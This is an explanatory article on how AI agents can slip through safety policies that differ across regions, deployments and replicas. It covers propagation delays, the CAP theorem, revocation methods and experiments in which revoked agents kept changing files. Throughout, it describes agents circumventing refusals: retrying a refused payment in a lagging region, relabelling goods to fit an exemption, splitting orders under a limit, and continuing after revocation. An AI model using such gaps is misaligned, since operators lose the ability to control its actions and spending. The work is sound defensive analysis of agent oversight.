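# How AI agents can exploit safety policies that differ across regions and deployments

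## What are inconsistent safety policies, and how could an agent use them?

A safety policy is a set of rules about what an AI system may do, such as how much money it may spend before a person has to approve. Operators usually write the policy once and apply it in many places, because the system runs in several data centres, under several product names and in countries with different laws. The policy is inconsistent when the same request gets different answers in two of those places. If the system only answers questions, some users get an answer that others do not. An agent, which acts on its own, can exploit the difference by carrying out an action in one place after being refused in another.

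### Agents and enforcement points

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by choosing and taking actions itself, usually through software tools. In the usual design, described in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026), a language model receives a task in ordinary language and decides each step based on what it has done and learned so far. A step may be a database query, a web request, an email or a sub-task handed to another agent. Nobody fixes the order or number of steps beforehand, so the same agent can follow a different sequence of steps each time it does the same task. Kaptein and colleagues have seen agents take anywhere from a handful of steps to thousands.

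The model acts on the outside world by writing tool calls, which other software executes. Each call names a tool and supplies the details, such as the payee and the amount for a payment. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats the tool call as the point where authorisation has to happen, because that is where a plan turns into an effect on the world. The paper also distinguishes the parties whose authority is involved: the user who asks for something, the operator who configures the agent and sets its policy, the agent with any helpers it starts, and the tool being called. A user can ask for things that the operator forbids, so an agent having a valid password does not mean that a given payment is allowed, and the payment itself has to be checked. An enforcement point is a place in a system where software checks an action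 against a policy and allows or refuses it.

A written instruction to the model is not an enforcement point. If an operator tells an agent never to spend more than 1,000 euros without asking, the agent will overspend without asking less often, but as Kaptein and colleagues point out, nothing stops the payment if the model goes ahead anyway. Human approval can be part of a real check when the software holds the action until a person agrees. But people cannot meaningfully review everything that a fleet of agents proposes, so operators have a reason to set a threshold and let small actions pass.

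One system often has several enforcement points. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, lists four common locations: inside the agent's own program, in a gateway in front of its tools, on its network connection, and in a small program that a coding agent runs before each tool call. All four can consult the same central service and still differ in what they let through. Shaw built and tested one such system and found that three of the enforcement points applied the policy in every test they could carry, while one skipped it for certain unusual inputs. In those cases, a setting determined whether the system would fail closed, which means refusing an action when it cannot confirm the current policy, or fail open, which means allowing the action. The default was to fail open and send an alert.

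### Why a policy has many copies

Large providers keep copies of their policies, called replicas, in different places. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, documents a typical arrangement in which customers change their permissions in one central store. For all commercial regions, that store is in Virginia. The system then sends each change to a read-only replica in every region and uses that replica to allow or deny requests from the region.

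A nearby copy responds faster than one across an ocean, which matters when every action needs a check. The copies also keep the service running if a network failure cuts a region off, because the region's replica can still approve and refuse requests. AWS warns that the permissions in force during such a failure may lack recent changes, and that even without a failure, a change takes time to become visible everywhere.

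### Windows and seams

Copies of a policy can disagree temporarily or permanently. A window is the time during which some enforcement points still apply an outdated policy. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* estimates that an edit to a policy on its service typically takes 2 minutes to spread, and potentially 7 minutes or longer. When a policy grants access to a group, a change in the group's membership typically takes several minutes to spread, and potentially hours. Until the change spreads, a person or program may still be able to use a role that an administrator has withdrawn. Removing a member from a group generally takes longer to spread than adding one, which makes it harder to cut off access quickly. Windows normally close without further action, but they are hard to eliminate because copies that must all change together have to wait for one another.

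A seam is a lasting difference between what two enforcement points allow. It persists because each point is applying its intended rule.

Some differences in safety policy come from product choices. A deployment is one way a company offers or runs a model, such as an app, a programming interface, an internal test set-up or a reseller's service, and companies give different deployments different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products with the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is available by application to organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research. This difference is deliberate, but whether such a difference is dangerous depends a good deal on whether something controls access to the deployment with weaker safeguards.

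Differences in law can also make safety policies inconsistent. The law firm Ashurst notes that the EU and the UK require "strong customer authentication" when an AI agent initiates a payment on someone's behalf. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, explains that the payer must then supply two of three kinds of proof: something they are, something they know and something they possess. A face scan on the payer's own phone, for example, supplies the first and third. A payment company that also serves customers outside the EU and the UK can run this check only where the law requires it, in which case its enforcement points will differ between regions for as long as the laws do.

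### A purchasing agent in three regions

Technical standards already cover agents that buy things on people's behalf. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is based on the observation that present payment systems are designed for a human who clicks "buy" on a trusted website. AP2 replaces the click with linked documents called mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment, which the parties can later use as evidence in a dispute. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, describes payments as moving from events that a user triggers to continuous processes governed by policy.

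Suppose a company lets an agent order supplies through a payment service with enforcement points in regions A, B and C, and the agent can send an order through any of them. In the morning, the agent can make payments of up to 5,000 euros each without human approval. At noon, the company lowers this limit to 1,000 euros. Regions A and B apply the change immediately, but region C applies it 60 seconds late. Region B also has a permanent exemption that keeps the limit at 5,000 euros for medical spare parts, because hospitals cannot always wait for approval.

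The agent now has two orders to place, one for laptops and one for spare parts, each for 4,000 euros. How the safety policy treats them depends on the region and the exact time.

| Region | Laptops, 12:00:30 | Laptops, 12:05 | Spare parts, 12:00:30 | Spare parts, 12:05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | needs approval | needs approval | needs approval | needs approval |
| B | needs approval | needs approval | allowed | allowed |
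| C | allowed | needs approval | allowed | needs approval |

The window in Region C is open to every product until 12:01, but its closing does not by itself undo the payments already made through it. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, stress that what withdrawing permission can prevent depends on how far an operation has progressed. Cancelling an agent's permission does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted, so somebody has to stop the request at the service executing it. A laptop order that C accepted at 12:00:59 may therefore ship, although C would refuse the same order two seconds later.

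Region B has the seam, which is narrower but permanent. How narrow it is depends on how the enforcement point in B recognises a spare part. If it relies on a product label that the agent writes into the order, laptops mislabelled as spare parts will get through too.

The agent could get round the limit more simply, without exploiting any difference between regions, by splitting the laptop order into four payments of 1,000 euros. Even region A would allow each of them. Using the same rule in every region would not prevent this, because the rule applies to each payment separately. Zhou and Zhang describe a related problem, in which a user authorises the purchase of one item and the agent passes the job to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one. Both stay within their own limit, but the user ends up with two items.

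### How an agent comes to use a gap

Windows and seams are both gaps in the policy, and an agent can come across one without looking for it. Suppose the agent sends the laptop order through region A at 12:00:30 and is refused. Its software treats the refusal like any other error and tries the other regions on a list in turn until region C accepts the order. No one planned to get around the refusal, and it may go unnoticed.

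Much ordinary software does this on purpose, because retrying elsewhere keeps services running. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many AI models, lets developers list several models in order of preference. According to OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks*, any error, including downtime or a moderation flag, can by default send the request to the next model. Developers have to switch this feature on, OpenRouter explains, "because it changes which model answers". A more limited version exists for recent Claude models. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its testing software, describes how a request that one model's safety classifiers decline can go to another model if Anthropic lists the second model as a permitted target. The option works only on Anthropic's own programming interface, and the software ignores it on the Amazon, Google and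 Microsoft clouds, so the same test can end in an answer on one deployment and a refusal on another.

Agents make retries harder to predict. Conventional transaction systems assume that a program will repeat the identical request after a timeout. Zhou and Zhang observe that an agent may instead reconsider, change the details, split the request or switch to a different tool. Each variation is another chance for the request to fall into a gap in the safety policies.

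A person can also direct the agent to the gap. An employee who has noticed that region C lags, or who knows about the exemption in B, could tell the agent to send the order there. An outsider could also direct the agent, because text in a web page or document can contain hidden commands that steer the model, as Shaw notes.

Finally, the agent may choose the gap because it helps with the task. It has learned from earlier orders, or from an error message, that B approves spare parts immediately while A makes it wait for a manager. Its goal of completing orders is enough reason to choose B, even if it has no objection to the rule. Kaptein and colleagues warn in general terms that constraints can push agents onto alternative paths that nobody anticipated. Their paper is conceptual and includes no experiments. Finding out how often current agents switch to a less guarded route would require tests.

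Only direction and choice require anyone to intend to use the gap. The damage can be the same in every case, with 4,000 euros leaving the account without the approval the company wanted. How the payment came about matters more for the remedy, since fixing a faulty retry routine is different from dealing with a dishonest employee. It may also matter for liability, but the law is unsettled. Ashurst considers it unclear who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its mandate, and Freshfields (2026), also a law firm, calls it a central question who is liable when a spending limit is breached.

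### Why software differs from a firm that relocates

People and companies have long looked for the place with the easiest rules. A venue is any of the regions, deployments, regulators or courts that an actor can choose between. Two established terms describe this choice.

Regulatory arbitrage means moving or restructuring an activity so that a more lenient rule applies. A bank does this when it books a loan through a foreign subsidiary because the capital requirements there are lower.

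Forum shopping is choosing the venue expected to decide most favourably, as when a plaintiff who could sue in several courts files in the one with a reputation for generous awards.

The purchasing agent can do both. It shops for a forum when it sends the laptop order to region C, and it restructures the activity when it relabels laptops as spare parts. It can also move more easily than the bank. To relocate, a bank may have to found a company, hire staff and obtain a licence, and the lenient rule must last long enough to repay these expenses. Economists therefore still have to ask whether firms find the move worthwhile. A bank that has not yet opened a foreign office can't use a gap that lasts 60 seconds. An agent may be able to change venue by changing one word in a tool call, so it can use short gaps as well as lasting ones. Probing is also easy, because the agent loses little when an attempt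 is refused and learns something about the venue.

On the laptop where Shaw ran the tests, the median time for a policy decision was between 39.5 and 91.8 milliseconds, depending on the enforcement point. A single agent that waited for each answer could therefore make roughly 650 to 1,500 checks in the 60 seconds before region C catches up, and a few copies working in parallel could make thousands. The language model usually takes longer than that to choose its next step, but an agent that can write code can put the calls in a loop. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026), a paper on withdrawing permissions from agents, describes the exposure under a time-limited permission as growing with the agent's speed multiplied by the permission's duration.

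Freshfields points out that agents can legitimately produce, within seconds, patterns of activity that a fraud check would have to distinguish from real anomalies. Speed alone therefore does not show that an agent is misusing a policy. The firm suggests giving these checks more information, such as the user's original instruction and the agent's transaction history.

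## Why can't every copy of a policy change at the same moment?

In the purchasing example, region C went on approving 4,000-euro laptop orders for 60 seconds after the company had lowered the limit. The company presumably wanted all three regions to switch together, but a policy change reaches other data centres as messages, which take time and sometimes get lost. A system with several copies can hide these delays and losses only by making someone wait, either the person who changes the policy or the agent whose action needs checking. If a connection fails completely, the wait can last as long as the failure.

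### When the link between two copies breaks

In 2000, the computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured that a web service cannot guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance all at once. Gilbert and Lynch proved this in 2002 in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, and engineers now call it the CAP theorem.

In the CAP theorem, consistency means that the copies together behave like a single machine that handles one request at a time, so a lookup that starts after a change has completed must return the new value or a later one. Availability means that every request to a working machine eventually gets a response. A partition is a network failure that splits the machines into groups that cannot exchange messages, and a service tolerates partitions if it keeps its other guarantees during one.

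The proof needs only two groups of machines. Suppose the link between regions A and C fails at 11:59. At noon, the company lowers the limit from 5,000 to 1,000 euros through region A. Availability requires A to confirm the change, even though no message can reach C. At 12:05, the agent sends its laptop order through C, which has to look up the limit. C has received the same messages as it would have if the company had changed nothing, so it must return the limit that would be correct in that case, 5,000 euros. The limit is now 1,000 euros, so consistency fails. Better software in region C would not help, because C has no information about the change.

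The designer has to give something up. Region A could withhold its confirmation until C has acknowledged the change, but the old limit might then stay in force everywhere. That would be consistent but possibly dangerous. Region C could fail closed and refuse the order. Or it could answer from its old copy, and so fail open for any action the old policy allowed and the new one forbids. A refusal may reach the agent within milliseconds, so the payment service seems to be working, but it is still unavailable by the theorem's definition because the lookup never returned a limit.

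Web companies often choose to keep answering requests during a partition. *Eventually Consistent* (2008), an article by Werner Vogels of Amazon on All Things Distributed, gives the company's shopping cart as an example. Customers can keep adding items on either side of the break, and the software merges the carts afterwards. A similar merge can't undo a payment that region C has already approved. If a policy check keeps answering from a stale copy, the agent can continue working, but a forbidden action may pass. Refusing can also cause harm, such as delaying a spare part that a hospital is waiting for.

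According to AWS's documentation, choosing availability means that if a region loses contact with the rest of the network, software there can keep logging in with long-term access keys indefinitely and can request new temporary credentials for at least 24 hours. Meanwhile, customers might be unable to remove permissions at all. An operator may then have to stop an agent in that region another way, such as by shutting down the machine it runs on.

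The theorem still allows designs that answer every request with the current value as long as the network loses no messages. The simplest one in Gilbert and Lynch keeps the value on a single designated machine, and all other machines forward their requests to it. Answers are always current, but a region that cannot reach the machine gets none. A variant adds timers. If no reply arrives within the longest possible round trip plus processing time, the local machine treats the message as lost and returns the last value it received, so old answers appear only during faults.

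Gilbert and Lynch also define Delayed-t consistency, a guarantee of how soon such a system must recover. Once messages have flowed without loss for longer than a set time t, lookups must reflect every change that completed before that period. This limits only the delay after the repair, so if the link to region C were down for six hours, the old spending limit could remain in force there for six hours plus t.

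### What fresh answers cost when nothing is broken

Partitions are fairly rare, so the CAP theorem does not explain why region C lagged on an ordinary day. An extension called PACELC also covers normal operation. If there is a partition (P), the system must trade availability (A) against consistency (C); else (E), it must trade latency (L), the time a request takes, against consistency (C).

Golab (2018), in *Proving PACELC*, derives the second half from a short inequality. Let *r* be the time a lookup takes, *w* the time a change takes until the system confirms it, and *d* the minimum time a message needs between the two machines. In a consistent system, a lookup and a change that overlap in time must satisfy

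*r* + *w* ≥ *d*.

Suppose the company changes the limit in region A while the system is checking the agent's order in region C. If the check returns the new limit, a message must have travelled from A to C after the change began. If it returns the old limit, the system must rule out that A had already confirmed the change before the check started, which requires a message from C to A. Either way, at least one message has to travel between the regions while the two operations are running, so their combined time cannot be shorter than the time that message takes.

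A system can divide this delay between checking actions and changing policies. At one extreme, every region checks actions instantly against its own copy, and each policy change takes *d* to complete. At the other, changes are instant and every check takes *d*. Golab cites earlier work showing that both extremes are achievable if message delays are constant. Delays vary in real networks, so practical systems wait for acknowledgements, which at least doubles the minimum delay.

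Slow changes and fast checks seem better for safety policies, since an agent may need thousands of checks between two changes. The delay from distance alone is also small. Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a message needs at least 40 milliseconds to cover 8,000 kilometres. Microsoft's *Consistency levels in Azure Cosmos DB*, the documentation for a database with copies in several regions, says that 99% of strongly consistent changes take two round trips between the farthest regions, plus 10 milliseconds. Over 8,000 kilometres, that is at least 170 milliseconds. Microsoft blocks strong consistency by default over longer distances because of the delay, but an administrator who lowers a spending limit once a month would hardly notice it.

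The number of copies is the harder problem. All Things Distributed describes the arithmetic with three quantities: *N* is the number of copies, *W* the number that must acknowledge a change before it counts as complete, and *R* the number that each lookup consults. If *W* + *R* > *N*, every lookup includes at least one copy that has the change. (Real systems need some further steps to make the guarantee watertight.) With three regions, there are several ways to set the numbers:

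| Copies that must acknowledge a change (*W*) | Copies consulted per check (*R*) | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | Checks are local, but one unreachable region blocks every policy change |
| 2 | 2 | One region can fail, but every check waits for a second region |
| 1 | 1 | Everything is fast, but a check can miss the latest change |

To make local checks fast, a service sets *R* to 1, but every copy must then acknowledge a change for the service to stay consistent. *N* can be in the tens or hundreds, and it is larger still if it includes the permissions that agents carry. An agent proves that it has permission by presenting a piece of data called a token. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* treats each token as a cached copy of a permission that existed when the agent received it. If the issuer waits for every holder to drop its token before confirming a revocation, a single offline agent can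 make the process hang or fail open.

High request volume also leads providers to let copies of a policy update at different times. According to AWS's *How to monitor and query IAM resources at scale*, the company's permission system handled a couple of thousand requests per second in 2011 and over half a billion per second by 2023. AWS says eventual consistency helps keep permission checks fast and available.

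### What each guarantee promises about a revocation

Consistency guarantees vary in strength. Microsoft's Cosmos DB offers five levels, and four of them provide clearly different guarantees to an operator who withdraws a permission.

| Guarantee | Promise after a revocation |
|---|---|
| Strong consistency | Once the system confirms the revocation, no check uses the old permission |
| Bounded staleness | A check may use the old permission, but only up to a set age |
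| Session consistency | The person who made the change sees it at once; others may not |
| Eventual consistency | All copies will agree at some point if changes stop, with no deadline |

Even strong consistency does not make all copies change at the same moment. Between the administrator's click and the confirmation, region A may already refuse an order that region C still accepts. Once the confirmation arrives, the operator knows that this mismatch has ended. If the account has at least three regions, Cosmos DB can drop a slow region from the group that must acknowledge a change, so that it doesn't delay the confirmation. The dropped region cannot answer lookups until it has caught up. If the database held a safety policy, that region would have to fail closed while the revocation took effect elsewhere.

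Bounded staleness limits how far a region can fall behind, but the limit can be loose. For accounts with several regions, the tightest setting in Cosmos DB is 100,000 updates or 300 seconds, whichever comes first. A spending policy rarely changes that often, so in practice the limit is 300 seconds. Microsoft enforces it by slowing down new changes when a region falls too far behind. That may suit a product catalogue, but in a policy store it could delay the next revocation while the lagging region continues to approve actions. It would be safer to stop that region from approving actions.

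Session consistency can mislead an administrator. If she lowers the limit and then looks it up, the system shows her the new value. The agent works in a different session and may still get the old one.

Microsoft warns that under eventual consistency, a client might read a value older than one it has already read. An agent's order that C refuses at 12:00:40 could therefore pass five seconds later in the same region, because a different replica answered. All Things Distributed explains that such reversals are easier to prevent when a client stays with one server, but an agent that retries through other regions switches servers.

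According to the same article, many websites only need the window to be shorter than the time until the customer loads the next page. A person probably takes a few seconds to do that, but an agent would not wait that long.

Even an up-to-date result from a policy check can go out of date before the agent acts on it. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has spent 9 credits of a budget of 10. Two one-credit operations are then checked at the same time. Each check correctly finds 9 credits spent and allows its operation, so spending reaches 11. The checks read the latest value, but nothing ties the permission to the spending that follows. Human approval can lengthen the gap between permission and action, since other operations may go ahead while a request waits for review. If a manager approves a payment at 11:50 and the agent sends it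 at 12:10, a consistent policy store helps only if the software checks again before paying.

### Delays that cloud providers document

The large cloud providers publish some estimates of how quickly permission changes take effect. Google Cloud last updated its estimates in August 2026. For Azure, an answer on Microsoft's Q&A support forum gives separate figures for ordinary role changes and for managed identities, which are accounts that software uses to log in.

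| Provider | Change | Documented delay |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Role or policy | Several seconds or longer |
| Google Cloud | Policy | Typically 2 minutes, potentially 7 minutes or longer |
| Google Cloud | Group membership | Typically several minutes, potentially hours or longer |
| Microsoft Q&A | Role assignment | Up to 10 minutes |
| Microsoft Q&A | Group or role membership of a managed identity | Can take several hours |

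These figures are hard to compare because some describe typical cases and others describe bad ones. An operator can plan around two minutes, but the words "or longer" mean that it cannot assume an agent has lost its access after seven.

The differences come partly from caches, which are local copies of data that software keeps for a while to avoid fetching it again. Azure's back-end services cache managed identities for around 24 hours, which explains the long delay for the kind of account an agent is likely to use. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* also lists caching as a cause, along with the time data takes to travel between servers, between zones within a region and between regions. A change may not be visible until the cached data expires. AWS advises customers to verify that a change has spread before important work depends on it.

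Looking up a policy does not confirm that a change has taken effect everywhere. AWS separates the control plane, where customers view and edit their policies, from the data plane, which decides whether to allow requests. The control plane shows an edit immediately, but the data plane may still be using the previous version. An administrator who lowers an agent's permissions and sees the new policy on screen has confirmed only that AWS stored it. To test whether it is being enforced, the administrator can attempt a harmless action that the new policy forbids in each region and see whether the system refuses it.

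AWS's procedure for ending sessions accounts for the delay in its own policy changes. Temporary credentials let a program act under a role for a limited time. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that AWS cannot revoke these credentials before they expire but can change what they permit, because it evaluates permissions at every request. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, the command to revoke active sessions attaches a new policy that denies everything to anyone who took on the role before a certain time. AWS sets this time about 30 seconds in the future to allow for the delay.

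Suppose an operator revokes an agent's sessions at 12:00:00, and the agent renews its credentials at 12:00:20 in a region that has not yet received the new policy. If the ban covered only sessions that began before 12:00:00, the new credentials would escape it and might remain valid for hours. If the cut-off is later than 12:00:20, they stop working when the policy reaches the region. The later cut-off does not make the policy arrive sooner, so the region still accepts the credentials until then. The ban also does not cover sessions that begin after the cut-off, so an operator who wants to shut the agent out permanently must also withdraw its permission to assume the role.

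Providers have begun to apply central policies directly to agents' tool calls. AWS's *Relevant News for N. Virginia* announced a product in 2026, available in thirteen regions, that checks each call against stored rules before allowing or denying it. The delays in the table are for general cloud permissions, and this product's delays may be shorter or longer. An agent that uses cloud storage or databases still depends on the general permissions.

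### Why slow removals are the unsafe direction

Withdrawing a permission late can do more harm than granting one late. An agent still waiting for a new permission can try again in a few minutes, but an agent that can still use a withdrawn one may make a payment or delete a file that nobody can recover. A safety engineer would therefore want withdrawals to take effect faster than grants, but at Google Cloud, removing a member from a group generally takes longer to take effect than adding one.

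The order in which updates arrive matters even for a routine transfer. Suppose a company moves its purchasing agent from a group with a 5,000-euro limit to one with a 1,000-euro limit. If the update adding the agent to the new group arrives before the one removing it from the old group, the agent belongs to both for a while and can still use the higher limit. If the removal arrives first, the agent briefly belongs to neither group, and its purchases have to wait.

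Google Cloud also lets customers write policies that deny an action to a whole group. An operator can then block an agent by adding it to the denied group, which should take effect sooner than removing it from a group that has permission. Editing the policy itself is typically faster still.

Different speeds can also create permissions the company never intended to grant. Suppose an administrator removes the agent from the group "buyers" at noon and, one minute later, edits a policy to let buyers read confidential supplier contracts. At Google's typical speeds, the policy edit takes effect at about 12:03, while the removal might take until 12:10. The agent could then read the contracts for about seven minutes, even though the central records never listed it as a buyer while buyers had access. Cosmos DB's remaining level, which Microsoft calls consistent prefix, would prevent this if the administrator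 made both changes in a single transaction, because each region would then show both changes or neither. Google built Zanzibar, its internal permission system, partly to keep such changes in order. An administrator without such a system can wait until the removal has taken effect everywhere before giving the group access to the contracts.

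## How much can an agent do before a withdrawn permission stops working?

In the 60 seconds that region C lags behind, an agent that places ten orders a second could place 600. At 4,000 euros each, they would cost the company 2.4 million euros. Vladyslav Parakhin's *The Bureaucracy of Speed* compares how well several methods of revoking a permission limit what an agent can do in such a window.

### Limits in time and limits in actions

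Suppose an agent takes *v* actions per unit of time. An action is unauthorised if the agent takes it after the issuer (the service that grants its permissions) has recorded a revocation.

The issuer can push the revocation by sending it at once to everyone who relies on the permission. The agent can keep acting until the message arrives. If the message takes time *d* to arrive and the agent can take up to *v* actions per unit of time, it can take at most *v* × *d* unauthorised actions.

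Alternatively, the issuer can grant a lease, a permission that expires after a set time, called its time to live (TTL), unless the agent renews it. To revoke a lease, the issuer only has to refuse the next renewal. In the worst case, the agent renewed just before the revocation and still has the full TTL left, so the limit is *v* × TTL.

An operation budget expires after a set number of actions, *n*, instead of a set time. If the agent has used *k* of them when the issuer revokes the permission, it has *n* − *k* left. After that it must ask for a new budget, and the issuer refuses. The agent can therefore take at most *n* unauthorised actions, however fast it works.

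Parakhin tested the formulas by simulating a sales agent that takes 100 actions per tick, the simulation's unit of time, and loses its permission at tick 0.

| Method | Limit | Setting | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed revocation | *v* × *d* | *d* = 5 ticks | 500 |
| Lease | *v* × TTL | TTL = 60 ticks | 6,000 |
| Operation budget | *n* | *n* = 50 | 50 |

A fourth method, checking with the issuer every 23 ticks, allowed 2,400 actions. All ten runs gave the same figures because the simulated agent never changes its pace. The figures confirm that the formulas describe the simulation, but they do not measure a real system. A tick also has no fixed length. If it lasts 10 milliseconds, the agent takes 10,000 actions per second and the lease lasts only 0.6 seconds.

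Real measurements are scarce. *Optional Traps* (2026) timed a revocation on Google Cloud that a suspicious login had triggered. The gateway refused the intruder's otherwise valid token within 303 milliseconds of the login, which is enough time to place three orders at a rate of ten per second. This was a single observation on one virtual machine, so the revocation message barely had to travel.

The operation budget's 120-fold advantage over the lease depends on the settings. In Parakhin's banking scenario, where ten agents each act with a probability of one half per tick, a budget of 60 actions allowed 32.3 unauthorised actions on average, compared with 29.9 for a lease and 14.9 for pushed revocation. Budgets help most against fast agents. A slow agent may take a long time to use up its budget, and if the budget has no expiry date, an agent that stops after 49 of its 50 actions can take the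 last one a week later.

Tighter limits also mean more renewals. Parakhin calculates that 2% of actions have to wait for a renewal with a budget of 50, and 10% with a budget of 10. Short leases have the same drawback. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes revocation as extremely hard or even impossible when recipients check tokens offline. One remedy it considers is to let every token expire after about five minutes, but the purchasing agent could place 3,000 orders in that time.

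### What an operation budget leaves open

The limit of *n* applies to each permission separately. If the company gives its agent a budget of 50 orders in each of eight regions, the agent can place 400 orders after the revocation. Software that retries refused orders in the next region would use up the eight budgets in turn. The regions could share one counter, but then their checks would have to wait for one another again.

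Parakhin's proof also assumes that the issuer has received the revocation when the agent asks for a renewal. This may not be true of an issuer with copies in several regions. If one copy receives the revocation after a delay *d*, the agent can keep renewing there until then and use one last budget afterwards, so the limit rises to *v* × *d* + *n*. With the simulation's numbers, that is 550 actions instead of 50. Leases have the same problem. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026), a paper on revoking authority that agents pass to one another, suggests allowing for *v* × (TTL + propagation delay), which comes to 6,500 actions. A budget's limit is therefore independent of the agent's speed only if every renewal goes to an up-to-date issuer.

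Finally, the budget limits how many actions an agent takes, but not how much harm each one does. Fifty actions could be 50 stock enquiries or 50 payments of 5,000 euros, totalling 250,000 euros. Parakhin acknowledges that a compromised agent could pick the most damaging actions its budget allows, and leaves this as an open problem. An operator could set the budget for payments in euros, but it is harder to find a unit for deleted files or leaked contracts.

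### When a revocation is complete

All these limits assume that the revocation, or the refusal to renew, eventually takes effect where the agent acts. To find out whether it has, an operator usually has to rely on status messages from the systems in between. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the revocation's path into six stages. They assume that the issuer sends its message to a receiver, a server that passes it on to the gateways checking the agent's tool calls.

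| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | A message about it is in the sender's queue |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the message |
| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored the message |
| C4 | Every gateway has switched to refusing and has sent a receipt |
| C5 | No forbidden action has taken effect during a set observation period |

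Liu and colleagues call a revocation complete only if C0, C4 and C5 hold for every gateway on a predefined list. Evidence for C5 must come from where the action would leave a trace, such as the database, because a gateway's own log may be wrong. Even then, the finding applies only to the listed gateways, the expected calls and the chosen period.

The argument for going beyond C3 compares two cases. In both, the issuer records the revocation and the receiver acknowledges and stores it. In the first, every gateway then starts refusing. In the second, the link between the receiver and one gateway breaks, and that gateway lets a payment through. An observer who sees only stages C0 to C3 has identical records in both cases, so whether they judge the revocation complete or incomplete, they will be wrong in one of them. The observer needs either evidence from the later stages or a further guarantee,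 for example that a gateway without fresh updates refuses requests.

Receipts from all gateways don't show that a revocation is complete either, since a forbidden call may have gone through before the last gateway switched. Liu and colleagues wrote a monitoring program that applies their full definition and compared it with two simpler rules in eight constructed cases, only one of them a complete revocation. A rule that stops at C3 classified all eight as complete, so it was wrong in seven. A rule that stops at C4 was wrong in five, and in three of those a violation had already occurred. The program made no errors, but the researchers wrote the cases themselves, so the results mainly illustrate the kinds of mistake that are possible.

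### Confirmed revocations that stopped nothing

To test this on real machines, Liu and colleagues rented 16 servers in Amazon's cloud. Keycloak, an open-source login server, sent signed revocations to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. The gateways sat in front of a file store and a database. The researchers then sent 225 calls, each of which would create a file or add a database row if a gateway let it through.

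With everything working, the gateways refused all 225 calls. The researchers then added a firewall rule that blocked only one receiver's connections to its gateways. The receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, but its four gateways allowed all 112 calls that reached them, and all 112 took effect. The other four gateways refused the remaining 113. After the researchers removed the rule and the receiver passed on the revocation, the gateways again refused every call. The researchers ran this sequence 30 times, and 30 more times on a newly built set of servers, with the same result each time.

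The researchers fixed the figure of 112 in advance when they assigned the calls to the gateways, so it is not a failure rate. If the isolated receiver had served two gateways instead of four, about half as many calls would have gone through. The experiment did not measure how often links break at this point in practice. It shows that a confirmed and stored revocation can leave half the gateways open, and that the calls they admit change real files and databases. A smaller test with a different policy engine produced the same kind of failure.

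Replayed calls stay the same after a refusal, so Liu and colleagues also tested a live agent. The agent ran on gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and worked on ten file and database tasks from MCPMark, a public benchmark. After the agent's first tool call, the researchers revoked its permission and waited until both receivers had confirmed the message. They ran each task twice with the revocation fully enforced and twice with the last link broken.

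| | Fully enforced | Last link broken |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Runs in which the agent made further calls | 17 | 18 |
| Further calls | 31, all refused | 344, all allowed |
| Resulting changes to files or databases | 0 | 145 |

The agent carried on with its task, and in 16 of the 20 runs with a broken link it changed something after losing its permission. It made far fewer calls when the gateways refused them, probably because it gave up or ran out of options, so comparing 31 with 344 does not show how much more dangerous a broken link is. Only 4 of the 60 runs, including 20 without any revocation, passed the benchmark's checks, and a more capable agent might make fewer but more consequential calls.

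An operator can repair broken deliveries by adding other routes for the message, but these add traffic. In a simulation with 1,000 gateways, Liu and colleagues combined pushed revocations with an independent repair route and set a ceiling of 8.1 messages per gateway in advance. When the fault blocked direct delivery to 20% of the gateways, the combination used 8.001 messages and allowed 0.877 outdated calls per gateway. Having the gateways regularly read a shared log took only 6.001 messages but allowed 50.549 outdated calls. With half the gateways blocked, the combination still allowed only 1.663 outdated calls, but it used 9.501 messages, which exceeded the ceiling. Whether the extra traffic matters depends on the operator. For a service that approves large payments, sending 3.5 more messages per gateway than the shared log requires seems worthwhile to prevent nearly 50 outdated calls.

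### Work that is already under way

Even when every gateway refuses new calls, earlier ones may still have consequences. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that an agent can leave behind queued jobs, scheduled tasks, reservations and credentials it has passed to others. Suppose the purchasing agent reserves laptops at 11:50 and queues a message telling another program to confirm the order at 18:00. At noon, the company cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees that its process has ended. At 18:00, the other program reads the message and buys the laptops.

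Zhu and Wang reproduced this kind of failure in a small local test that used harmless records in place of real actions. In each run, they scheduled an action and then tried to stop it. In both runs where they only cancelled the action, the worker process acknowledged the cancellation, but the action still went through. It also went through when they withdrew the underlying authority without adding a block at the point of execution. When they added that block, the action failed in both runs. A company would therefore have to tell the laptop supplier or the payment service to reject anything that relies on the old permission.

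The software that runs agents also often cannot guarantee that cancelling a run stops every action already under way. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, found that a tool call already running on a separate thread could still take effect after the software had reported the run as cancelled. *Airlock* (2026) notes that under Agent2Agent, a protocol for handing tasks from one agent to another, a service tries to cancel a task, "but success is not guaranteed".

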